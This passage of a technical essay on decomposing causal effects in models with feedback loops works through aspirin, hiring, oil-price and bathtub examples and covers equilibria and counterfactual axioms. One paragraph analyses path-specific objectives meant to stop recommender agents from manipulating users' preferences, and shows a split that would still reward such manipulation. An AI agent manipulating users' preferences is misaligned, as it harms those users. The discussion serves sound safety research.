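These also add up to 2.5, but now a walk counts as direct or indirect depending on its first arrow. The walk $X \to Y \to M \to Y$ counts as direct because it starts with $X \to Y$, even though it later passes through aspirin.

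Without feedback, this calculation and the previous one give the same result, and Pearl switches between them. For the manufacturer who wants to remove the headaches, Pearl recommends the natural direct effect, which is 1 in the aspirin model. But patients on a headache-free drug would still take aspirin for their stomach pain, and the aspirin would make that pain worse, so their pain would rise by 1.67 rather than 1.

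### Counting simple paths only

A third approach applies Pearl's definition of path-specific effects to the simple paths and keeps the return arrow, $Y \to M$, at its baseline value throughout. The aspirin equation becomes

$$M = aX + cY_0 + U_M,$$

where $Y_0$ is the patient's pain at dose 0. The rewritten model has no loop. Its direct path carries $d = 1$ and its path through aspirin carries $ab = 0.5$. That leaves

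$$\frac{ab + d}{1 - bc} - (ab + d) = \frac{bc(ab + d)}{1 - bc} = 1.0$$

of the total effect unassigned. One can report this remainder separately as the contribution of feedback, but it belongs to neither path.

Economists who trace the flow of money through an economy have separate names for a path's effect with and without the loop. Defourny and Thorbecke's *Structural Path Analysis and Multiplier Decomposition within a Social Accounting Matrix Framework* (1984) calls the product of the coefficients along a simple path its "direct influence", even if the path goes through a mediator. In the aspirin model, the direct influences are 1 and 0.5. A path's "total influence" includes the loop and equals the path's term in Mason's rule, here 1.67 or 0.83. The sum of the total influences is the "global influence", 2.5.

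Defourny and Thorbecke applied this method to a table of the South Korean economy in 1968. The table linked 59 accounts for industries, households, and workers and other factors of production. An extra 1,000 won of spending on construction raised the output of mining by 68 won. Measured by total influence, about a quarter of this increase came along the direct arrow from construction to mining, and slightly more through the cement industry. Both shares include money that circulated through the rest of the economy on the way.

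### Where the calculations disagree

Four groups of walks make up the total effect, and the three calculations differ only in how they treat the two groups that go round the loop.

| Walks | Formula | Value | Sorted by last arrow | Sorted by first arrow | Simple paths only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X \to Y$ | $d$ | 1 | direct | direct | direct |
| $X \to M \to Y$ | $ab$ | 0.5 | indirect | indirect | indirect |
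| Start with $X \to Y$, then go round the loop | $\dfrac{bcd}{1 - bc}$ | 0.67 | indirect | direct | unassigned |
| Start with $X \to M$, then go round the loop | $\dfrac{ab^2c}{1 - bc}$ | 0.33 | indirect | indirect | unassigned |

If $c = 0$, the last two rows are zero and every calculation gives $d$ for the direct part and $ab$ for the indirect part. The choice of calculation therefore doesn't affect the result in a linear model without loops.

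Sorting by first or last arrow works in linear models of any size, as long as the cause lies outside every loop. Let $k_j$ be the coefficient of $X$ in the equation for variable $j$, and $T_j$ the total effect of $X$ on $j$. Let $B$ be the matrix of coefficients among the variables other than $X$, and let $G = (I - B)^{-1}$. The effect on $Y$ is then

$$T_Y = k_Y + \sum_j B_{Yj}\,T_j \qquad\text{and also}\qquad T_Y = \sum_j G_{Yj}\,k_j.$$

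The left sum has one term for each last arrow, and its direct part is $k_Y$. The right sum has one term for each first arrow, and its direct part is $G_{YY}k_Y$. The two direct parts differ by the factor $G_{YY}$, which is 1 whenever the outcome lies on no loop. The two calculations therefore still agree if the only loop is elsewhere in the graph, such as one in which aspirin causes headaches that lead to more aspirin. Such a loop still creates a remainder when one counts only simple paths.

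### Why no choice of arrows gives the natural indirect effect

In a model without loops, Pearl's natural indirect effect is the path-specific effect in which the arrows $X \to M$ and $M \to Y$ carry the change in $X$ while $X \to Y$ stays at baseline. In the aspirin model, no choice of arrows produces it, because it includes the walk $X \to Y \to M \to Y$ but excludes the walk $X \to Y$. The arrow $X \to Y$ would have to carry the change in dose for the first walk and stay at baseline for the second.

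One can confirm this by going through all the options. The graph has four arrows, each of which either carries the change or stays at baseline, so there are sixteen possible choices. They yield only seven formulas:

$$0, \quad d, \quad ab, \quad ab + d, \quad \frac{d}{1 - bc}, \quad \frac{ab}{1 - bc}, \quad \frac{ab + d}{1 - bc}.$$

The natural indirect effect, $b(a + cd)/(1 - bc)$, is not among them. With the present coefficients, it and $ab + d$ both equal 1.5, but this is a coincidence, since $ab + d$ consists of different walks, $X \to Y$ and $X \to M \to Y$. Reducing $c$ to 0.4 lowers the natural indirect effect to 0.875 and leaves $ab + d$ at 1.5.

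Calculating the natural indirect effect requires solving two systems. In the first, the dose is 1 in both equations, which determines how much aspirin the patient takes. In the second, the dose is 0 and the patient takes that same amount of aspirin. The drug's direct effect on pain is present only in the first system. Without feedback, this makes no difference, because the amount of aspirin doesn't depend on the pain. With feedback, part of the extra aspirin is a response to pain that the drug caused directly.

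Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen also define a more flexible operation, the path intervention, which assigns a value of the cause to an entire path. To keep the results well defined, they do not allow one path in the chosen set to be the beginning of another. In a graph without loops, one path from $X$ to $Y$ cannot be the beginning of another such path, since a path that has reached $Y$ cannot return to it. With a loop between $Y$ and $M$, $X \to Y$ is the beginning of $X \to Y \to M \to Y$. So extending path interventions from simple paths to walks would not help unless one also dropped this rule.

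### Is the choice only a convention?

A sceptic could reply that calling the third value in the table direct or indirect is a matter of taste, since everyone agrees on all four values and their sum. The sceptic could add that nonlinear models without loops already involve such choices, as with the drug that works only in combination with aspirin.

The sceptic is right that no fact about the model is in dispute. Anyone who knows the four coefficients can calculate every split, and an analyst who reports all four rows of the table has left nothing out. But people usually report just two numbers, and then the choice is unlike the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, where either reading determines the other. Take a different drug, with no feedback:

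$$M = 3X, \qquad Y = 0.5M + X.$$

This drug's natural direct and indirect effects are 1 and 1.5, the same as in the aspirin model. But a headache-free version would raise pain by 1 for this drug and by 1.67 for the original. The natural effects alone are therefore not enough to tell the two cases apart.

The splits can give indirect effects with opposite signs. Suppose that pain makes patients cut back on aspirin, with $c = -1.5$. The loop gain is then −0.75, so step-by-step adjustment still converges to the equilibrium, and the total effect is about 0.86. Sorting by last arrow gives a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of −0.14, because patients on the drug end up taking less aspirin than before. Sorting by first arrow gives a direct effect of 0.57 and an indirect effect of 0.29, because the headaches, taken alone, still lead to more aspirin and more pain. Both results are correct,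 so calling "the effect through aspirin" harmful or helpful is ambiguous unless the analyst also says which change in the world would remove it.

The right split depends on the question, as an example from hiring shows. Let $X$ be 1 for applicants from a group that an employer favours and 0 for others, $M$ their qualifications and $Y$ their rate of hiring. Jobs provide experience, so hiring also improves qualifications. The coefficients are those of the aspirin model, on an arbitrary scale. A court in a discrimination suit asks how group membership affects the hiring of people with given qualifications, so the answer is 1. For a legislator who wants to predict what gap will remain after a ban on asking about group membership, Pearl suggests the natural indirect effect, which is 1.5. This is correct on the day the ban takes effect, when qualifications still reflect the old hiring practices.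 As hiring becomes more equal, so do qualifications, and the gap shrinks in steps from 1.5 to 1.1, then 0.94, and eventually 0.83. A legislator interested in the long run should therefore sort paths by their first arrow.

The same ambiguity can affect a proposed criterion for training AI agents. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to stop agents from manipulating things for which a good reward is hard to specify, such as the preferences of a recommender system's users. The method trains the agent to maximise only the part of its effect on reward that does not run through those things. The paper's models have no loops, because each variable has a separate copy for every time step. But suppose someone applied the method to an equilibrium model with the aspirin model's coefficients, where $X$ is the recommender's policy, $M$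 the users' preferences and $Y$ their engagement. The effect "not through preferences" would be 1 if preferences stay at their baseline, and 1.67 if one cuts only the arrow from policy to preferences.

The difference of 0.67 comes from engagement that changes users' preferences in ways that lead to more engagement. An agent trained on the larger figure would still be rewarded for changing preferences, which the criterion is supposed to prevent. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this in their own models by cutting the arrows into the protected variables from the agent's actions and from the rest of the environment, so the figure closest to their intention is 1. This removes only the agent's incentive to change preferences. In their simulation of a recommender, users' preferences still drifted under this kind of training, though more slowly, and they also drifted when the recommendations were random.

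### A dispute about oil prices and interest rates

Economists have faced this choice when estimating how oil prices affect output. When oil becomes more expensive, output tends to fall, and the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, may raise interest rates, which reduces output further. The interest rate is a mediator inside a loop because the Federal Reserve also reacts to inflation and output. Dufour and Wang (2025), in *Transmission channels, dynamic mediation, and higher-order impulse responses*, describe two earlier attempts to measure the interest rate's part in the decline. In 1997 Bernanke, Gertler and Watson calculated how much output would have fallen had the interest rate stayed fixed, and attributed the rest of the decline to monetary policy. Kilian and Lewis removed only the interest rate's direct response to the oil price, kept its responses to inflation and economic activity,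 and found a much smaller role for policy.

Holding the interest rate fixed corresponds to sorting by last arrow, which would assign 1.5 to policy with the coefficients of the aspirin model. Removing only the direct response corresponds to sorting by first arrow, which would assign it 0.83. But the real disagreement had other sources too. Kilian and Lewis (2009), in *Does the Fed Respond to Oil Price Shocks?*, an earlier working paper, also used a different measure of oil prices, replaced estimates of monthly GDP with an index of economic activity, and ended their main sample in 1987 instead of 1995. They concluded that the policy responses had no large cumulative effect on the economy, whichever hypothetical policy they are compared with. Holding the interest rate fixed also does not always assign policy the larger part. If the Federal Reserve mainly cut rates when output fell, the return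 arrow would be negative and the order could reverse, as it does in the aspirin model with $c = -1.5$.

Holding the interest rate fixed also has a practical problem. Kilian and Lewis cite Hamilton and Herrera's earlier finding that keeping the rate constant would have required policy changes larger than any in the historical record. A model estimated from ordinary policy may not predict the effects of such large changes well. Removing a single response departs less from past policy, but it also assumes that everyone else would behave as before.

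Dufour and Wang divide the effect in another way, using a model that follows the economy month by month. They choose a date between the shock and the outcome, record how far the shock has moved each variable by that date, and calculate how much each movement contributes to the outcome. The contributions add up to the full effect whichever date they choose, but the size of each contribution depends on the date. A mediator's early movements affect other variables, and if the chosen date is late, those effects count as contributions of the other variables.

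They find that the rise in consumer prices during the first six months after an oil supply shock accounts for much of the later fall in US industrial production. When they use later dates, they attribute most of the fall to other variables, which by then have absorbed the effects of the price rise. The importance of consumer prices therefore depends on the date. The interest rate contributes little at every date they consider, because the shock moves it too little and too briefly.

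## Nested counterfactuals with no value or several

In the linear aspirin model, each way of dividing the drug's effect started from the same solution, because a single linear loop with a gain other than 1 has exactly one equilibrium. Other systems may have several equilibria or none. This is a bigger problem for mediated effects than for total effects, because a nested counterfactual requires solving the equations more than once under different interventions, and any of these steps can have no solution or several.

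### Where the calculation can fail

To find $Y_{x,M_{x^*}}$ for one patient, keep the patient's background factors unchanged throughout and proceed as follows:

1. Set $X$ to $x^*$ and solve all the equations.
2. Read off the mediator's value, $m$.
3. Set $X$ to $x$ and replace the mediator's equation with $M = m$.
4. Solve the remaining equations and read off $Y$.

The natural direct effect also needs $Y_{x^*}$, which comes from the solution in step 1. The natural indirect effect swaps $x$ and $x^*$ in the four steps, so $Y_{x^*}$ requires another solution.

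Step 1 fails in the simplest possible loop:

$$M = Y, \qquad Y = M + X.$$

This model combines the two small examples from Bongers and colleagues. Any shared value of $M$ and $Y$ is a solution at $X = 0$, and there is no solution at $X = 1$. Bongers and colleagues point out that at $X = 0$ the model allows any probability distribution over the shared values, since the equations do not determine a particular one.

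Let the dose go from 0 to 1. $M_0$ can be any number $m$, and $Y_0$ then equals $m$. Step 4 gives $Y_{1,m} = m + 1$, so the natural direct effect is $(m + 1) - m = 1$ for every $m$, even though neither term in the subtraction has a unique value. The total effect and the natural indirect effect do not exist, because they depend on $Y_1$ and $M_1$, and the model has no equilibrium at $X = 1$.

Step 2 causes no problem if all solutions from step 1 give the mediator the same value, even if other variables differ. Step 4 cannot fail if every loop runs through the mediator, because fixing the mediator breaks them all. If another loop remains, step 4 can fail even if the model had exactly one solution before the mediator was fixed.

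Bongers and colleagues give a five-variable example in which an intervention removes the solution. Two of the variables form a loop with a gain of 1, and a third variable cancels the loop's effect. Fixing the third variable at 1 removes the cancellation, and the equations then generally have no solution. Also fixing a variable in the remaining loop restores a solution.

The same thing can happen with stomach pain. Suppose that patients take aspirin, $M$, and an antacid, $A$, in proportion to their pain, and that the antacid relieves exactly as much pain as the aspirin causes:

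$$M = Y, \qquad A = Y, \qquad Y = X + M - A.$$

The aspirin and antacid terms cancel, so $Y = X$ and the total effect of one unit of the drug is 1. With the antacid as the mediator, the natural direct effect requires holding $A$ at its baseline value, $A_0 = 0$, while raising the dose to 1. This gives $M = Y$ and $Y = 1 + M$, which have no solution, so the natural direct effect does not exist. The natural indirect effect does not exist either, because setting $A$ to $A_1 = 1$ at dose 0 requires $Y = Y - 1$.

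### A model with two equilibria

Having several solutions causes a different problem from having none. Let $X$, $M$ and $Y$ be 0 or 1, for whether a patient takes the drug, takes aspirin and is in pain:

$$M = Y, \qquad Y = M \text{ or } X.$$

The patient takes aspirin ($M = 1$) exactly when in pain ($Y = 1$), and either the drug or the aspirin is enough to cause pain. On the drug, the only equilibrium is $M = Y = 1$. Off the drug, the equations reduce to $M = Y$, which allows two equilibria. In the low one, the patient has no pain and takes no aspirin. In the high one, the patient takes aspirin for pain that the aspirin sustains.

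| Quantity | Starting from the low equilibrium | Starting from the high equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| $M_0$ and $Y_0$ | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| $M_1$ and $Y_1$ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| $Y_{1,M_0}$ | 1 | 1 |
| $Y_{0,M_1}$ | 1 | 1 |
| Total effect, $Y_1 - Y_0$ | 1 | 0 |
| Natural direct effect, $Y_{1,M_0} - Y_0$ | 1 | 0 |
| Natural indirect effect, $Y_{0,M_1} - Y_0$ | 1 | 0 |

In the low equilibrium, the direct and indirect effects add up to 2, while the total effect is 1. This gap comes from interaction rather than the loop, since either cause is sufficient alone. The loop adds the second column of results. Both nested counterfactuals equal 1 in either case, so all the ambiguity comes from the plain baseline, $Y_0$.

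The two columns can describe two patients with the same equations and background factors who differ only in their history. For example, a patient who once took the drug and then stopped would stay in the high equilibrium. If 70% of untreated patients are in the low equilibrium, all three average effects are 0.7, but the 70% can't be calculated from the model. The equations allow any average from 0 to 1.

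### Two copies of one patient

A standard device for computing counterfactuals is the twin model, which contains two copies of every variable. Both copies obey the original equations and share the same background factors. If the original model is $v = f(v, u)$, the twin model is

$$v = f(v, u), \qquad v' = f(v', u).$$

One copy of the model represents what happened, and the other represents what would have happened. The modeller can intervene on each separately. To compute $Y_{x,M_{x^*}}$, the modeller sets the dose to $x^*$ in the first copy, and sets the dose to $x$ and the mediator to $m$ in the second. The modeller keeps only the cases where the first copy also gives $M = m$, then repeats this for every possible $m$. The natural indirect effect needs a third copy because it takes the mediator's value from a patient on the new dose and compares the result with the same patient at baseline.

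Saha and colleagues relate the twin model to Pearl's three-step procedure for counterfactuals: infer the background factors from what happened, apply the intervention, and predict the result. In a model without loops, the background factors and the interventions determine everything in a copy, so both copies agree if they undergo the same interventions.

When there are several equilibria, the two copies can be in different ones. If the binary patient is off the drug in both copies, the twin model has four solutions, because each copy can be in either equilibrium. In one of these solutions, a patient without pain "would have" pain if everything were exactly as it is. Observing that the patient has no pain doesn't rule this out, because it identifies only the first copy's equilibrium. The copies share only background factors, which don't determine the equilibrium.

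Bongers and colleagues deal with this by defining each counterfactual distribution relative to a particular solution of the twin model. This definition is consistent, but the analyst must choose the solution. They also warn that the common requirement of a unique solution in the original model does not guarantee a unique one after an intervention, and the antacid model is an example of this.

### When changing nothing has an effect

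Setting a mediator to the value it would have had anyway should change nothing. This rule is the composition law:

$$\text{if } M_x = m, \text{ then } Y_{x,m} = Y_x.$$

The identity $Y_{0,M_0} = Y_0$ fails in the binary model if $M_0$ and $Y_0$ come from different equilibria. Suppose an analyst takes $M_0 = 1$ from the high equilibrium and $Y_0 = 0$ from the low one. Then $Y_{0,M_0} = 1$, so giving the patient their own baseline amount of aspirin appears to cause pain, even with no change in the drug.

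Pearl uses the composition law to turn the definition of the natural direct effect into something researchers can estimate. He expands the first term, $E[Y_{x,M_{x^*}}]$, over the possible values of the mediator. To write the second term, $E[Y_{x^*}]$, in the same form, he replaces $Y_{x^*}$ with $Y_{x^*,M_{x^*}}$, which the composition law permits. Leaving out covariates, the result is

$$NDE = \sum_m \big(E[Y_{x,m}] - E[Y_{x^*,m}]\big)\,P(M_{x^*} = m).$$

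The formula also assumes that $Y_{x,m}$ is independent of $M_{x^*}$. Pearl makes the same substitution in deriving a formula for non-experimental data, and the corresponding formula for the indirect effect depends on it as well. For a single patient in the binary model, the definition gives $Y_{1,M_0} - Y_0$ and the formula gives $Y_{1,M_0} - Y_{0,M_0}$:

| Source of $M_0$ | Source of $Y_0$ | Effect of "changing nothing", $Y_{0,M_0} - Y_0$ | Direct effect by definition | Direct effect by the formula |
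|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| high | high | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| high | low | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| low | high | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Pearl's identity $TE(x, x^*) = NDE(x, x^*) - NIE(x^*, x)$ follows by cancelling terms and does not need the composition law, but each symbol must stand for the same quantity wherever it occurs. An analyst who takes $Y_0$ from the low equilibrium for the total effect and from the high one for the direct effect gets 1 = 0 − 0.

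Choosing a whole solution and reading every baseline value from it restores the composition law in the binary model, but not in every model. A solution with $M = m$ still satisfies the equations after an intervention fixes $M$ at $m$, so the old outcome always remains possible, but it may no longer be the only one. In the antacid model at dose 0, for example, the unique solution has every variable at 0. Fixing the antacid at 0, its existing value, leaves the equations $M = Y$ and $Y = M$, which have infinitely many solutions.

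### Axioms for models with and without unique solutions

Logicians have worked out which rules of counterfactual reasoning survive in models with loops. Galles and Pearl (1998), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Causal Counterfactuals*, studied three:

- **Composition** is the law above.
- **Effectiveness** states that a variable set to a value has that value.
- **Reversibility** concerns two variables, $W$ and $Y$. If setting $W$ to $w$ makes $Y$ equal $y$, and setting $Y$ to $y$ makes $W$ equal $w$, then $Y$ already equals $y$ without either intervention.

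For models without feedback, they proved that composition and effectiveness are sound and complete, meaning that the inferences derivable from these two rules are exactly the valid ones. Reversibility is the additional rule for models with feedback. When solutions are unique, reversibility holds because the pair $(w, y)$ satisfies both equations and must therefore be the solution.

Reversibility produces a contradiction when applied to the binary model at dose 0. Fixing aspirin at 1 makes pain 1, and fixing pain at 1 makes aspirin 1, so pain must be 1 when neither is fixed. By the same argument with zeros, pain must also be 0.

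Reversibility also fails in the philosopher David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, in which "if A had happened, B would have" is true when B holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours where A happens. The low equilibrium illustrates why this is reasonable. The patient is not in pain and has not taken aspirin, but if they had taken aspirin, they would have been in pain, and if they had been in pain, they would have taken aspirin. Fang and Zhang (2023) proved in *A Characterization of Lewisian Causal Models* that causal models with unique solutions fit the stricter version of Lewis's account, with a single most similar world, exactly when no chain of counterfactual dependence leads back to its start. A feedback model can therefore have unique solutions and still not fit this version.

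Halpern (2000), in *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*, extended the logic to models with no, one or many solutions. He uses two kinds of statement:

- $[X \leftarrow x]\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds in every solution after setting $X$ to $x$.
- $\langle X \leftarrow x\rangle\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds in at least one such solution.

In the binary model, $[X \leftarrow 0](M = Y)$ is true because, in both equilibria, the patient takes aspirin exactly when in pain. Neither $[X \leftarrow 0](Y = 0)$ nor $[X \leftarrow 0](Y = 1)$ is true. An analyst can therefore state that $M = Y$ under this intervention, even though the model does not determine the value of $Y_0$.

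If there are no solutions, every statement about "all solutions" is trivially true. With the antacid fixed at 0 and the dose at 1, "pain is 0 in all solutions" and "pain is 7 in all solutions" are both true. A sensible reading of "pain would be $y$" must therefore also require that at least one solution exists, a condition Halpern's language can express.

The same test can be applied to nested counterfactuals by checking every solution in step 1 and every solution in step 4. In the binary model, $Y_{1,M_0} = 1$ is then definitely true. The natural direct effect remains indefinite because $Y_0$ does, but it can only be 0 or 1. Knowing this is useful to someone who only wants to know whether the drug can prevent pain directly.

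Halpern revised the axioms accordingly. Reversibility now implies only that *some* solution contains both values, if the other variables also agree, so the binary model no longer yields a contradiction. Composition likewise implies that the old outcome still holds in some solution.

The antacid model is a counterexample to Halpern's remark that the version of composition for all solutions is also valid. To meet Halpern's assumption that each variable has finitely many values, we can restrict every variable to 0 or 1, with $1 + 1 = 0$, and replace the minus sign with a plus. At dose 0 the only solution is still all zeros, and fixing the antacid at 0 still allows pain to be 0 or 1. For models with loops, the later axioms in Halpern and Peters (2021), *Reasoning About Causal Models With Infinitely Many Variables*, omit this stronger version.

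### Laws that permit several outcomes

*Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024) gives up unique outcomes even in models without loops, by letting an equation return a set of permitted values. In Beckers's example, an untreated patient dies, and a treated patient may or may not recover. Unlike a deterministic model, his model has no hidden factor that determines whether treatment would have saved the patient who died, so it is true both that the patient might have recovered and that they might not have.

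Formally, a law with several outcomes is a feedback loop of one variable with several solutions. A footnote in Beckers's paper, crediting Joris Mooij, shows how to write such a law as an ordinary equation in which a variable depends on itself. The equation holds if the variable has one of its permitted values and otherwise becomes $X = X + 1$, which has no solution.

Beckers adds a rule that the twin model lacks. If an equation's actual inputs recur in a counterfactual world, the equation must produce the same output there as it actually did. If a treated patient recovered, then "had they been treated, they would have recovered" is true, even though the equation also allowed death. This rule guarantees the stronger version of composition.

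The rule does not directly help with deterministic loops. Each equation in the binary model already returns a single value for each input, so there is nothing to hold constant. The ambiguity comes from combining the equations. Beckers also restricts the theory to models without loops.

One could adapt the idea by treating aspirin and pain as a single variable with two possible states off the drug and one on it. For an untreated patient in the low equilibrium, Beckers's rule keeps $Y_0$ at 0, so the total effect of the drug is 1. For a patient already on the drug, the rule does not determine what would have happened without it, because both equilibria were possible and neither occurred. This seems right for total effects. But merging the variables makes it impossible to intervene on aspirin alone, which a nested counterfactual requires.

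Not everyone accepts the rule. Barbero (2026), in *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws*, uses similar models but, as Beckers describes the approach, holds constant only the variables that the intervention cannot influence. If a coin was tossed and landed heads, it does not follow under this approach that it would have landed heads had someone tossed it. Beckers objects that an intervention that sets a variable to its actual value should not create new possibilities.

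Barbero replies with the example of a coin toss that happened to prevent a disastrous declaration of war. On Beckers's reading, tossing the coin would have prevented the war, and a government that based its policy on this claim would conclude that it should conduct diplomacy by tossing coins.

For a feedback system, each side is right about a different question. An account of what the drug did to a particular patient should keep that patient's equilibrium, but a prediction for a new patient should allow for both equilibria because nobody has observed which one applies.

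### Undefined effects and effects that data cannot reveal

Statisticians call a quantity unidentified if it has a definite value that the available kind of data cannot determine. Suppose half of all patients recover with a treatment and half recover without it. The treatment may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and prevent everyone else from recovering. Each patient has a definite treatment effect in both cases, but a randomised trial cannot determine it because the results would be the same.

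Pearl's effect along $X \to Z \to W \to Y$ is unidentified in this sense, even though the model has no feedback, and even when all the background factors are independent. Shpitser and Pearl, in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, give a complete account of which counterfactual probabilities experiments can determine.

Feedback makes identification harder even when every solution is unique. In the linear aspirin model,

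$$M_0 = \frac{U_M + 0.8U_Y}{0.6}, \qquad Y_{1,m} = 0.5m + 1 + U_Y.$$

Both contain $U_Y$, so Pearl's independence condition fails unless the researcher has measured whatever makes $U_Y$ vary. This doesn't matter in this model because the natural direct effect is 1 for everybody. If the drug's direct effect depended jointly on aspirin and $U_Y$, the average direct effect would still exist, but researchers generally could not determine it from an experiment that randomised both drug and aspirin.

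Knowing every equation and the full distribution of background factors would not determine the value of an undefined effect, though extra information about the patients sometimes can. In the binary model, researchers might measure pain before giving anyone the drug and find 30% of patients in the high equilibrium. If they take each patient's observed state as the baseline, all three average effects are 0.7. A rule for choosing an equilibrium could also supply the information missing from the model.

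If there is no equilibrium, no measurement can give the natural direct effect on equilibrium pain a value. In the other model, a trial could still hold the antacid at 0, give half the patients the drug and compare the two groups' pain. Suppose each day's aspirin matches the previous day's pain and everyone starts at 0. Pain then rises by one unit a day on the drug and stays at 0 without it, so the measured effect is 7 after one week and 14 after two. Both figures are correct for those days, but pain on the drug never reaches an equilibrium.

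## How fixing the signal on one arrow can leave no equilibrium

In the antacid model, holding the antacid constant left pain without an equilibrium. This cannot happen in a simple SCM, which Bongers and colleagues define as one where every subset of the equations is uniquely solvable. They prove that a simple SCM stays simple whichever variables one fixes. But path-specific effects need edge interventions, which can remove the only equilibrium even in a simple SCM.

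### Node, edge and path interventions

An edge intervention takes a set of arrows, $\alpha$, and a constant $a_{ji}$ for each arrow $j \to i$ in the set. It changes only the equations that these arrows enter. The equation for variable $i$ becomes

$$V_i = f_i\big(\{a_{ji} : j \to i \text{ in } \alpha\},\ \{V_j : j \to i \text{ not in } \alpha\},\ U_i\big).$$

The cause $V_j$ keeps its own equation, whereas a node intervention on $V_j$ would replace it and so cut every arrow into $V_j$.

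Suppose all background factors in the original aspirin model are zero and the dose rises from 0 to 1. Fixing the amount of aspirin at 0, a node intervention, gives a pain level of 1. Fixing only the signal from aspirin to pain at 0, an edge intervention, also gives a pain level of 1, but the patient takes 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 units of aspirin, which no longer affect the stomach. Pain is the same in both cases because aspirin has only one outgoing arrow. If aspirin also acted on a third variable that fed back into the loop, only the node intervention would stop that part of the feedback.

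Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen arrange interventions in a hierarchy. A node intervention has the same effect on all other variables as an edge intervention that puts the same constant on every arrow leaving that node. Path interventions are more general than edge interventions. Suppose that $W$ acts on $A$, $A$ acts on $M$ and $Y$, and $M$ acts on $Y$. A path intervention can change $W$ along $W \to A \to M \to Y$ alone. $M$ then responds to the value $A$ would have under the new $W$, while $Y$ responds directly to the value $A$ actually has. An edge intervention cannot do this for a whole population, because it uses the same constants for everyone and $A$ differs from person to person. For one patient with known background factors, all these values are constants, so Pearl's rewriting of the equations amounts to an edge intervention on that patient.

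Estimation requires stronger assumptions at each level of the hierarchy. An ideal randomised trial could test the assumptions behind node interventions. Edge interventions that give one variable two values at once need assumptions about how the same person would behave under conflicting treatments, and experiments generally cannot test these assumptions. Path interventions that no edge intervention can reproduce remain unidentified even under these assumptions.

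Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen built the hierarchy for graphs without loops. In a graph with loops, the equations for an edge intervention may have no solution.

### A bathtub with a pump for a drain

Water runs into a bathtub at rate $I$ and out at rate $O$. The greater the depth $D$, the faster the water drains. In suitable units,

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = I - O, \qquad O = D.$$

With an inflow of 1, the water settles at a depth of 1. If the inflow rises to 1.2, the depth settles at 1.2, so the total effect on depth is 0.2.

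To find how much the depth would have changed without the drain's response, we hold the signal from depth to outflow at its old value, 1. In practice, one could replace the drain with a pump that removes one unit of water per unit of time at any depth. The water then rises by $1.2 - 1 = 0.2$ per unit of time without end. (A real tub would eventually overflow, and a different model would apply.) There is no equilibrium because inflow stays at 1.2 and outflow at 1. The effect on depth at any given time still exists, for example 2 after ten units of time, but the effect on equilibrium depth is undefined.

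*Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (Blom, van Diepen and Mooij, 2020) analyses a fuller version of the bathtub, in which depth acts on outflow through water pressure. The strength of gravity, $g$, determines how much pressure a given depth exerts, and the equilibrium depth is proportional to $1/g$. On the moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, the water would settle at about six times the depth, with the same pressure and outflow as on Earth. A smaller $g$ weakens the arrow from depth to outflow, and the equilibrium depth rises without limit as $g$ approaches 0. At $g = 0$ the arrow is cut, and an equilibrium exists only if no water flows in.

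They also describe a way to hold the outflow constant that does leave an equilibrium. Someone adds or removes water with a hose until the ordinary drain produces the desired outflow. This replaces the equation that balances inflow and outflow but keeps the drain's equation, so the depth settles at whatever level gives that outflow. A complete description of an experiment that holds the outflow fixed must therefore say which equation is replaced.

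Heating controllers can fail in the same way as the bathtub. Desai and colleagues describe controllers with integral action, which keep a running total of the gap between the setpoint and the measured temperature and use it to set the valve. Normally, raising the setpoint from 20 to 21 degrees raises the room's equilibrium temperature by 1 degree. But suppose the sensor is stuck at 20, so the signal from temperature to controller stays at its old value. The measured gap is then always 1 degree, so the running total keeps growing and the valve keeps opening until it reaches its limit.

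In the bathtub model, the equilibrium equation for depth is $D = D + (I - O)$. Depth cancels, so the other variables do not determine it. The model was therefore not simple even before any intervention, and it does not test the guarantee for simple SCMs. Also, since only depth affects outflow here, fixing the signal fixes outflow itself, which is a node intervention.

### Stabilising arrows

The arrow from depth to outflow is stabilising because it belongs to a loop that counteracts disturbances. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) observes that a system's stability often depends on such negative feedback, so an analyst has to check stability again after an intervention. Similarly, Mooij and colleagues define stability relative to a particular set of node interventions, so a system may be stable under the interventions in one set and unstable under others.

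*A Practical Approach to Causal Inference over Time* (2024) gives the example of a pole balanced on a moving cart. With $C$ for the cart's position and $A$ for the pole's angle, its equations are roughly

$$C_t = -0.71A_{t-1}, \qquad A_t = 0.71C_{t-1} + 1.41A_{t-1},$$

plus random disturbances. The cart's movements counteract the pole's tendency to fall, and disturbances die out. If someone fixes the cart at 0, the angle grows by 41% at every step. Fixing the angle instead does no harm, because the cart then has a constant signal to follow.

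Just weakening the cart's response can make the pole fall. The paper also considers an intervention that pulls the cart, with adjustable strength, towards a target. The paper's equations imply that the system becomes unstable once the cart makes less than about 83% of its usual response.

With the cart fixed, the pole still has an equilibrium because an angle of exactly 0 satisfies the equation, but the slightest disturbance moves the pole away from it. An edge intervention can likewise leave an equilibrium that the system never reaches, or leave no equilibrium.

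### A loop that is active in neither world

Now take a simple SCM. Suppose that a drug has two effects. Patients who are not on the drug take aspirin for their stomach pain, and aspirin does not irritate their stomachs. Patients on the drug no longer take aspirin for pain, but the drug makes their stomachs sensitive to any aspirin they take for other reasons. In equations,

$$M = (1 - X)Y + U_M, \qquad Y = XM + U_Y.$$

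To see that the model is simple, note that each equation determines its own variable when the others are given. Substituting the aspirin equation into the pain equation gives

$$\big(1 - X + X^2\big)\,Y = XU_M + U_Y.$$

The bracket equals $(X - \tfrac12)^2 + \tfrac34$, so it is never below 0.75. So the two equations together also have exactly one solution for every dose.

An edge intervention can feed one dose into the aspirin equation and another into the pain equation. The four combinations of 0 and 1 give:

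| Dose in the aspirin equation | Dose in the pain equation | Equations | Aspirin | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
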